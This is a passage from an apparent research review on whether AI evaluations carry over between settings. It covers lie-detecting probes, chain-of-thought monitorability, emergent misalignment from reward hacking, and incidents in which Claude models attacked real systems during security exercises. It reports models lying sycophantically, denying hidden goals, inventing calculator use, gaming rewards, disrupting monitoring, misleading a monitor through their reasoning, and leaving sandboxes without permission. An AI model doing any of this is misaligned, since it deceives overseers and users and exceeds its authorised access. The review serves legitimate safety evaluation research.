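Here w_A is the direction from the training domain, w_B is the direction from the test domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Weighting by Σ matters because the activations vary little along most directions, so those directions barely affect the scores. In an invented example, two uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 100 and 1, and the two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so the probes look almost opposite. Their weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because they disagree only on the second dimension, where the activations vary little.

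The weighted similarity predicted AUROC almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), compared with an R² of 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The fit is close because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe B ranks its own kind of data almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores closely follow B's will also rank it well. Evaluators need labelled examples from the new region to train B before they can use the formula, and they could use those examples to measure probe A's AUROC directly.

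Post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into a chat assistant, seems to make sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Before post-training, probes for four kinds of truth (all but ethics) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they did not test whether it causes the behaviour. Evaluators can't assume that a probe's results from before post-training will still hold afterwards.

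### A direction the model may not use

Researchers can test whether a direction matters to a model by steering, or adding the direction to the model's activity and seeing how the output changes. Ying and colleagues did this in the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,024 factual questions. They measured log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer), where the wrong answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, increasing the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, reducing those odds by about 7%.

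If the model used the general direction to choose its answers, we would expect steering along it to help. One explanation for the result is that the general direction is only a blend of specific ones. For example, a model could compute "true in the real world" and "true in this story" separately and use each for its own kind of question. A probe that added the two could then detect truth in both settings, even if no part of the model used the sum.

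These effects are small, and the test favoured the specific directions, most of which came from the same kind of factual material as the questions. The general direction also mixed in sycophancy, and the direction for sycophancy alone lowered the difference even more. The fitting method also matters. Bajwa and Poesio found that, for deception, logistic regression detected better and the difference of averages steered better, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy. A direction that steers badly may therefore be a poor estimate of one the model uses.

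### When the truth and the expected answer always coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why a probe that scores perfectly on honest behaviour may measure something other than truth. In the paper's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
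| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose researchers train a probe for the secret bit on rounds with allies only. A probe for the prescribed answer would get the same labels, so it would have the same weights and scores. The training data can't show which of the two the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". The toy assistant had the same problem, because harmfulness and listed words always coincided in its test set.

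In rounds with rivals, the two labels are opposites. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one, so the AUROC of 0.75 in the earlier example would become 0.25. The two scores on rival rounds therefore always add up to one:

AUROC for the secret bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

An AUROC near zero for the secret bit is therefore the same result as an AUROC near one for the prescribed answer. It doesn't show that the model hid the truth or stopped representing it, though it could easily look that way.

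Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered allies truthfully almost every time and lied to rivals in every test round. The model answered with letters whose meaning changed each round, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning which letter came next. At the final layer, a probe trained only on ally rounds had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival rounds. A probe trained on both kinds of rounds scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they contained the secret bit even when the model lied.

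The argument does not determine which label an ally-only probe will follow. In two other models, which learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-only probes followed the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

A similar reversal occurs with ordinary facts. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) had two models judge factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. According to Ying and colleagues, it shows that when a model is told to deceive, probes follow the answer the instructions call for, not the truth.

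Training a new probe for each setting can exaggerate how much the model's representation of truth changes between settings. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. New probes trained only on the ally rounds for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival rounds. A single probe, trained on one reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. The two methods differed most on a wording where the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one scored 0.986, although both were perfectly accurate on ally rounds.

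Freezing a probe is not always better than refitting it. When Jayabahu moved a frozen probe from this game to one in which the model had to work out the bit, its AUROC fell to 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. Evaluators who see a difference between settings should therefore report results for both the frozen and the refitted probe.

Jayabahu states several limits. The prompt contains the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything the model believes. In the version where the model had to work out the bit from two quantities, a mixed probe in Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and then reached 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But no model in that version deceived rivals reliably. Mixed training also used about 700 examples, while ally-only training used about 350. Jayabahu did not compare equal amounts, so we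 don't know how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. An evaluator whose model has never been caught lying may also have no labelled lies to mix in.

### The same words, true and false

Al Zami and colleagues studied this ambiguity in the Liars' Bench benchmark. In one part of it, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they can answer. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 125 of 139 lies were these denials, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without looking inside the model, compared with 0.12 for the benchmark's own probe.

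The researchers built a direction from the model's activations while it played honest and deceptive characters. Adding characters who falsely deny knowledge improved the ranking, but mainly because the direction responded to the words of a denial. They then kept only replies with the exact text "I do not know the answer" (78 lies and 112 honest replies). On these replies, their main character-based directions did no better at the middle layer than random directions could.

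The researchers found a better direction by comparing the same scripted denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could answer. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. This test controls for wording as the rival rounds in Jayabahu's game control for truth, by including cases where the competing explanations give different predictions.

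### Better directions and more varied training

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether a probe fails to transfer because its training data lack the right information or because it picks the wrong features. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-play lies and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They broke the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and kept the first 100. They then searched for the components that worked best on labelled examples of the new lies, but still trained the probe's weights only on role-play data.

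Between 8 and 15 components were enough to raise the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 on false reports about insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. The information needed for detection was present, but the original probe had given too much weight to features that worked only for role-play.

This search needed labelled lies from the new region, which an evaluator would not have in advance, so it shows only what is possible. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest on each component and judge whether the contrast would carry over. The 19 components it rated highest gave AUROCs of 0.881 and 0.662, closing 78% and 25% of the two gaps. These results come from one model and one training set.

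Another approach is to train on many more kinds of lie. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most of the lies contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the text. Their largest probes are small neural networks that combine information from several layers and many tokens. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where agents are told to carry out a hidden task alongside an ordinary one. The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the text of the agent's actions. Performance was still improving when they ran out of training data.

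Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models trained to hide a goal, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. Cooney and colleagues had found that a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type did little better than chance on such models. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers classified correctly, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so some of the failure came from the threshold for classifying an answer as a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues got AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, including their own.

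This is the strongest evidence so far that a probe can transfer to lies that nobody could recognise from the text, since the same denial is a lie from one model and honest from another. But the probe may add little to asking the model directly. Comparing the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to "Did you respond truthfully?" gave a median AUROC of 91.3% on the eight models, against 90.8% for the probe.

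### What a score shows about a change of mechanism

A probe can transfer perfectly even though the mechanism has changed. Suppose the toy assistant computes whether each request is harmful, both in chats and in longer tasks, but uses the result only in chats, while the list of suspicious words controls refusals in longer tasks. A probe for harmfulness could still have an AUROC of 1 in both settings. A probe can also fail when the mechanism has not changed, for example if the assistant uses rule A everywhere but represents harmfulness along a different direction in longer texts.

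| AUROC in the new region | How the mechanism could be the same | How the mechanism could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | The model uses what the probe reads in both regions | The model still represents it, but something else now controls the output |
| Near 0.5 | The probe relied on a feature that is uninformative in the new region | The model no longer computes what the probe read |
| Near 0 | One rule produces the expected answer throughout, and the probe follows that answer | The model reports the truth in one region and uses a separate rule to reverse it in the other |

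If a probe scores low in a new region, training another probe on labelled examples from that region can narrow down why. If the new probe works, the information is still present. If it fails, the information may be missing, or a simple classifier may be unable to read it at that layer. Neither result shows what controls the model's output, because testing that requires an intervention.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model themselves to change its behavior on a known trigger. When its instructions say that the user is an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. For free users, it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's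 denials.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in its free-user role may "believe" it has no hidden goal, so its denial is not a lie and the probe's low score is correct. Alternatively, the denial may be a lie that the probe fails to detect. In either case, an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would find low scores and could wrongly conclude that it has no hidden goal. A gap like this could also make a probe-based estimate of how often a switch is on in deployment inaccurate.

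## Whether written reasoning is equally informative on all tasks

Researchers need labelled lies to train a probe, but anyone can read the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write that this text may reveal that a model intends to misbehave, and they call it a fragile opportunity for AI safety.

According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In one test from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra searched records of AI agents for sabotage. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless records, it caught 99% of the sabotage when it saw the agents' reasoning and actions, but 54% when it saw only their actions.

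A model could use its written reasoning to reach an answer, or it could settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that leads to it. Both processes can produce the same transcript, and evaluators who rely on written reasoning usually assume the first. If a model uses one process on some tasks and the other elsewhere, it is switching mechanisms, and what evaluators learn about its reasoning on the first set of tasks may be wrong for the second.

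### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation behind three short pieces of reasoning written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model had to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the root is 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the answer is 4. The traced path to "0.8" started from the 0.64 in the problem and went through the square root of 64, so the model had carried out the step it wrote down.

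The second problem replaced the square root with the cosine of 23423, which the model can't compute without a tool. It gave a value anyway and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign that it had computed a cosine, even roughly.

In the third case, a user said they had worked out the cosine problem by hand and got 4, and asked Claude to check. Claude wrote that the cosine is 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the 4. This time Claude got 0.8 by working backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. When the researchers suppressed the features for the user's answer, Claude stopped giving an answer based on it.

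The first and third transcripts contain almost the same steps, so a reader could not tell from the arithmetic that the model had worked forwards in one and backwards in the other. Checking the final answer might not help either. If 23423 is in degrees, its cosine is about 0.92 and the correct answer really is 4. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.76 and the answer is 3.)

These are three prompts in one model, and the researchers chose them because the tracing worked. They got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their cases as "existence proofs" from a biased sample. When they varied the wording and the mathematical function in the third problem, the model still worked backwards fairly often, though less often than on the original prompt. The evidence is also stronger for the third case than for the second, because suppressing the hint changed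 the original model's output. In the second case, the researchers only failed to find a cosine calculation in a map that captures a small part of what the model does.

### Answers that a probe can predict in advance

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used many more examples. They studied five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a statement about history contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a social interaction is acceptable.

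Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers built a difference-of-averages probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations at that last colon, before it had written anything. For each task, they trained on 500 questions and tested on another 500. The accuracies below are averages over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Accuracy with it | AUROC of the probe, lowest to highest model |
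|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 86% | 86% | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Sports | 72% | 82% | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.688 to 0.878 |

On the first two tasks, the reasoning hardly improved accuracy, and the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. On logical deduction, the probe did much worse, and Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out many of those answers while writing the reasoning.

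However, the gain in accuracy is only a rough guide. Written reasoning helped about equally on sports and logic, but the answers on sports were much easier to predict. Within the logic task, the pattern is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24 percentage points) and had the most predictable answers, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable answers.

The researchers also steered the models along the probe's direction at each position after the prompt, to check whether the models use the information the probe detects. In many cases, this flipped more than half of the models' correct answers. Steering with random vectors of the same length flipped fewer, but still had a sizeable effect in the smaller models, probably because strong enough steering in any direction makes a model guess.

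The reasoning that accompanied the flipped answers was often coherent. Sometimes the model invented a false fact that supported the new answer, and sometimes it stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues argue that the second pattern shows the direction acting on the answer itself, since the text didn't support the change.

The steering experiment shows that the direction can control the answer while the model writes, but it doesn't quite show that the answer was fixed before the reasoning. The steering began after the colon and continued during the writing, so it didn't change the activations that the probe had read. To test whether those early activations commit the model to an answer, researchers would have to alter only them and let the rest of the run proceed normally. The steering also had little effect on a reasoning model, the type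 that is trained to reason at length before answering and whose reasoning evaluators most want to read.

### When the test changes the mechanism

A more direct check is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models rarely changed their answers. The models often kept their answers even when the researchers inserted a mistake that implied the opposite answer. These results suggest that the models weren't using the text, though Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that a test of this kind can itself make a model stop using it.

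One study examined how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed the second "511" to "611". The model should then write 641 if it relies on the written number, or 541 if it gets the result some other way. Across five such steps and 256 problems, the altered number determined the next one only 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the last step, where the model just had to copy the sum into its answer, it copied the altered sum only about half the time.

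The researchers then let the model continue after the change and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. In 73%, the model explicitly corrected the error. In 23%, it reached the right answer without explicitly correcting the error, for example by adding an odd extra step that made the wrong number fit. In only 3%, it carried the error through to a wrong answer.

So the model usually detected the change. A model has good reason to ignore a number it has detected as wrong, so we learn little from this about how it uses a correct one. Kang and colleagues recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier positions it draws on, during 20 unaltered sums. When they forced the model to use these patterns while processing an altered step, it followed the altered number more often. They also made the change inside the network instead of in the text. The model mostly followed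 changes made at layers 5 to 19 but mostly kept its original answer when the change was made at earlier or later layers. The researchers suggest that the early layers check the reasoning for errors, so a change made after this check goes undetected.

The layer result could also arise because the copied activity already carries information beyond the altered digit by the middle layers. The attention experiment avoids this problem because it changes only the text. But it also puts the model in a state that never occurs naturally, so it shows that the written number can control the next step, but not how often it does so in an ordinary run.

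In the toy assistant's terms, reasoning with an error and reasoning without one are two input regions, and the model seems to switch mechanisms between them. Evaluators who insert errors collect all their evidence in the first region and then apply it to the second. The model can switch only if it has another way to get the answer. GPT-OSS-20B can often add three-digit numbers without the written steps, which is partly why Kang and colleagues chose the task, but it couldn't make this switch on a problem that it can't solve internally.

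### Why harder tasks should need the text

Korbak and colleagues give a structural reason to expect this. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and while it generates each token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If a problem needs a longer chain of dependent steps than the layers can carry out, the model has to use the text as working memory, writing down an intermediate result and reading it back in.

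Test results fit this argument fairly well. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research paper behind OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor and that frontier models are generally but not perfectly monitorable. The logic task result in the probe experiment is also consistent with the argument.

However, a model may need to produce text even when it doesn't need the content. When the Astra study added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler, still allowing no written reasoning, accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%. The numbers had nothing to do with the problems, so they presumably helped by giving the model more positions at which to compute. Written reasoning could help partly in the same way, in which case the accuracy gained from it would overstate how much of the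 model's computation a reader can see. The filler made little difference on most other tasks and lowered accuracy on one.

### Models need the text less than they used to

Fewer problems now require models to write out their steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

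The Astra study estimated the same ability across 31 short-answer benchmarks by measuring the time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model gets right half the time. The researchers think Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5. The estimate is shaky because Astra scored nearly perfectly on ten of the benchmarks. The real data alone gave 2.5 hours. The researchers got about 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them all. The same method gives a time horizon of only a minute and a half at an 80% success rate.

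The accuracies on individual tasks don't depend on imaginary benchmarks, and they are more useful to an evaluator. These are some of the results without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| School mathematics problems | 84% | 97% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
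| KenKen (an arithmetic grid puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Progress has been very uneven across tasks. Astra can follow ten lookups in a row without writing any of them down, but it still fails most sudokus. Its time horizon on individual benchmarks ranges from about 15 seconds for KenKen to more than two hours for spotting sabotage from actions alone. The time a task takes a person is therefore a poor guide to whether the model needs to write out its reasoning.

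OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the causes of the trend. One is lower perplexity, meaning that a model predicts text better after its initial training. Models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Astra reportedly passes its activity through the same layers several times, which would allow longer chains of steps before it has to write anything. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over the content of its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning, though it calls both of its measures imperfect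 stand-ins for monitorability.

Recent models have become better at evading monitors, but OpenAI thinks that for Astra this risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

Training can also make written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that reduces a reader's uncertainty about the model's output, as measured by mutual information. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less revealing. For models they hadn't degraded, monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

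The last result matters because mutual information alone doesn't show whether the reasoning or the answer came first. When Claude worked backwards from the user's hint, its reasoning predicted its answer perfectly. A monitor that only needs a warning about the answer could still use such text, but the same text would mislead an evaluator who wants to know why the model gave that answer.

### Which findings carry over to which tasks

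Before extending a finding about written reasoning to a new task, evaluators should measure the model's accuracy on that task with and without the reasoning. Suppose a model solves 15% of KenKen puzzles without writing and 95% with it. It then needed to write something on at least 80% of the puzzles. If evaluators have found that the model relies on its written steps in KenKen, they can reasonably expect the same on other puzzles with a similar gap, though the filler result is a reason to check that the content of the steps matters too. They shouldn't expect it on arithmetic, where the model is always right without writing and the steps could be decorative. Similarly, the results on three-digit sums aren't evidence that the steps are decorative on problems the model can't solve without writing.

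A task's difficulty doesn't make written reasoning informative unless writing out the steps also improves the model's accuracy. The cosine problem was too hard for Claude with or without written steps, and it made up a value or took one from the user. Hints can make the reasoning less informative even on tasks where written steps help a lot, because the model can use the hint to reach an answer without doing the work. Evaluators who measured the improvement on plain questions would have to measure it again on questions that contain a suggested answer.

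The gap also has to be measured again for each new model. On the lookup task, GPT-5.5 still failed more than a third of the time without writing, but Astra never failed. A finding that GPT-5.5 relied on its written steps there would therefore not be evidence about Astra.

The part of a task that needs written reasoning may not be the part that matters for safety. An agent might need pages of reasoning to carry out complicated sabotage but none to decide to do it. Evaluators could then expect to find the plan in the written reasoning, but not necessarily the motive.

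## Models that behave well in chat and badly in long agent tasks

Good behaviour in ordinary conversations can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in a long agent task, where it uses tools and may take hundreds of actions before anyone checks the result. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is an influential experiment on this. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model gains reward during training by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program can make it return an object that counts as equal to everything, so it matches whatever answer the tests expect.

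### Chat training after reward hacking

MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their models some reward hacks, either by describing the hacks in the prompt or by training the models on invented documents about them (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on Anthropic's own coding tasks, where the hacks worked. The models learned to hack and also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when a narrow bad behavior spreads into wider misbehavior like this.

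The researchers then gave these models safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on agent tests, depending on the test. For example, if a model sabotaged its work in 40% of runs before the safety training, 70% remaining would mean it still did so in 28% of runs afterwards. An evaluator who saw only the chat results would have concluded that the training had removed the misalignment.

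Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three other measures worked: preventing the hacking, using more diverse safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues put the reduction from inoculation at 75% to 90%. The success of more diverse training suggests that safety training can work on agent tasks. The chat-like training probably failed on them because its prompts were too different from agent tasks.

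### Two attempts to repeat the result

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models because they had no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems with three built-in hacks. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them. When the researchers instead taught the hacks through about 70,000 invented documents, only the Olmo models learned to hack.

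The models' misalignment was much less consistent than their hacking. A small Olmo model with both the documents and the prompt had the highest average rate of misaligned responses across several tests, at 14.8%. It misbehaved in 71% of runs on a test called "frame colleague", but gave misaligned answers to only 4.4% of a standard set of short questions. It also misbehaved in only 3% of runs on a test of whether it would disrupt its own monitoring, so the difference between questions and actions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

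Hacking may not explain all of this misalignment. In two of the four models, the documents alone raised the average before any training with rewards, which did not happen in Anthropic's experiment. A control version of the small Olmo model, trained on the same tasks with the hacks disabled, also became slightly more misaligned.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and the larger GPT-OSS model on a wider range of hackable coding tasks, without telling them that any hacks existed. Both models found hacks by trial and error and attempted them more often on new tasks, especially coding tasks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking. But both scored close to zero on the six misalignment tests from the Anthropic experiment, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted its monitoring, as it had before the training.

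| | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS |
| Source of the hacks | Documents or prompt | Documents, prompt or both | Trial and error |
| Training tasks | Anthropic's production coding tasks | Contest problems with three hacks | Varied coding tasks with many hacks |
| Wider misalignment | Strong and consistent | Inconsistent | Almost none |

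The studies differ in how the models learned about the hacks. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that a model that learns about hacks from documents may come to see reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. A model that discovers hacks for itself may just learn a set of useful tricks. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies also differ in their models, tasks and training methods. The choice of models is probably not the whole explanation, since both Kimi and GPT-OSS became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them directly on examples of bad behaviour.

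Neither study added chat safety training after the hacking, so they test whether hacking leads to wider misalignment but not whether chat training then hides it. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post also asked whether they had looked for misalignment using the training prompts. The question is reasonable because a model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the ones it was trained on.

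### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. But when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the same questions 22.3% of the time.

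An evaluator would have trouble guessing such a cue. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Hitler's biography, paired with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never identified as Hitler. Some did identify as Hitler when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

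The experiment closest to Anthropic's had a milder result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction and almost never without it. Some misalignment survived the chat training, but far less than the 70% in Anthropic's worst case. The rate may be lower because a chat question in Python format is much closer to the chat training than a long agent task is.

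A later Anthropic study, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), found a cue that is easier to explain, namely whether misbehaving can earn reward. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 production tasks that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model carried out unauthorised attacks, which the model they started from never did. The trained model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no way to earn reward by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues conclude that it seeks reward within each task. If so, it could be following the same rule everywhere, and the rule would produce bad behaviour only where that behaviour can earn reward.

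### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

In 2026, Claude models attacked real systems while taking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, involving Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Each model was doing a "capture the flag" security exercise, in which it had to find a piece of secret information belonging to a fictional company. The prompts didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open.

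The conditions were also unusual. The incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In two incidents, the intended target stopped working partway through, so the model could no longer complete the exercise properly. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted systems. Anthropic has since added such exercises and is adapting its audits to cover runs of thousands of turns.

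Before release, Anthropic compared two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had trained on a few tasks designed to teach it appropriate boundaries. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 less aligned.

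### What happened when researchers edited the evidence

Mythos 5 and the internal research model repeatedly wrote that the internet they had reached was simulated. In July, Anthropic concluded that they believed this, but by September it had decided that the models' own statements weren't enough to support such a strong claim. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from its run in isolation, the copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

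Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning, but about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra caught far more sabotage when it could read the agents' reasoning.

To find out what influenced the models, the researchers restarted each one from a point in its transcript, edited what it had just seen or written, and let it continue.

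| Model | What the researchers added | What they measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Wrote that the target might be real | 11% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Acted outside its sandbox | about 45% | about 45% |
| Internal research model | A thought that the setting was real | Backed off within 10 turns | 5.5% | 100% |
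| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | Accessed the real system | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Accessed the real system | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | Accessed the real system | 69% | 0% |

Signs that the situation was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote, but it gave up its original plan only when the researchers added an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet. In 22% of those runs, it still looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real but usually assumed that the exercise covered it. Further proof that the company was real therefore made no difference, but making it clear that the model lacked permission did.

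The researchers also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns after reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity makes it more likely to keep going.

All these experiments began in the middle of a run, so some of the bad behaviour may just be the model continuing what it was already doing. The experiments can't show how often a model would start to misbehave.

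### Recreating the conditions in simulation

To test models from the beginning, Anthropic had an automated auditor simulate the model's environment. One simulation recreated the capture-the-flag exercise, with a simulated internet and no solution within the systems the model was permitted to access. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

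Another simulation gave a model ordinary software tasks that it could finish only by going outside its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

| Model | Severely harmful action in capture the flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox in software work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
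| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

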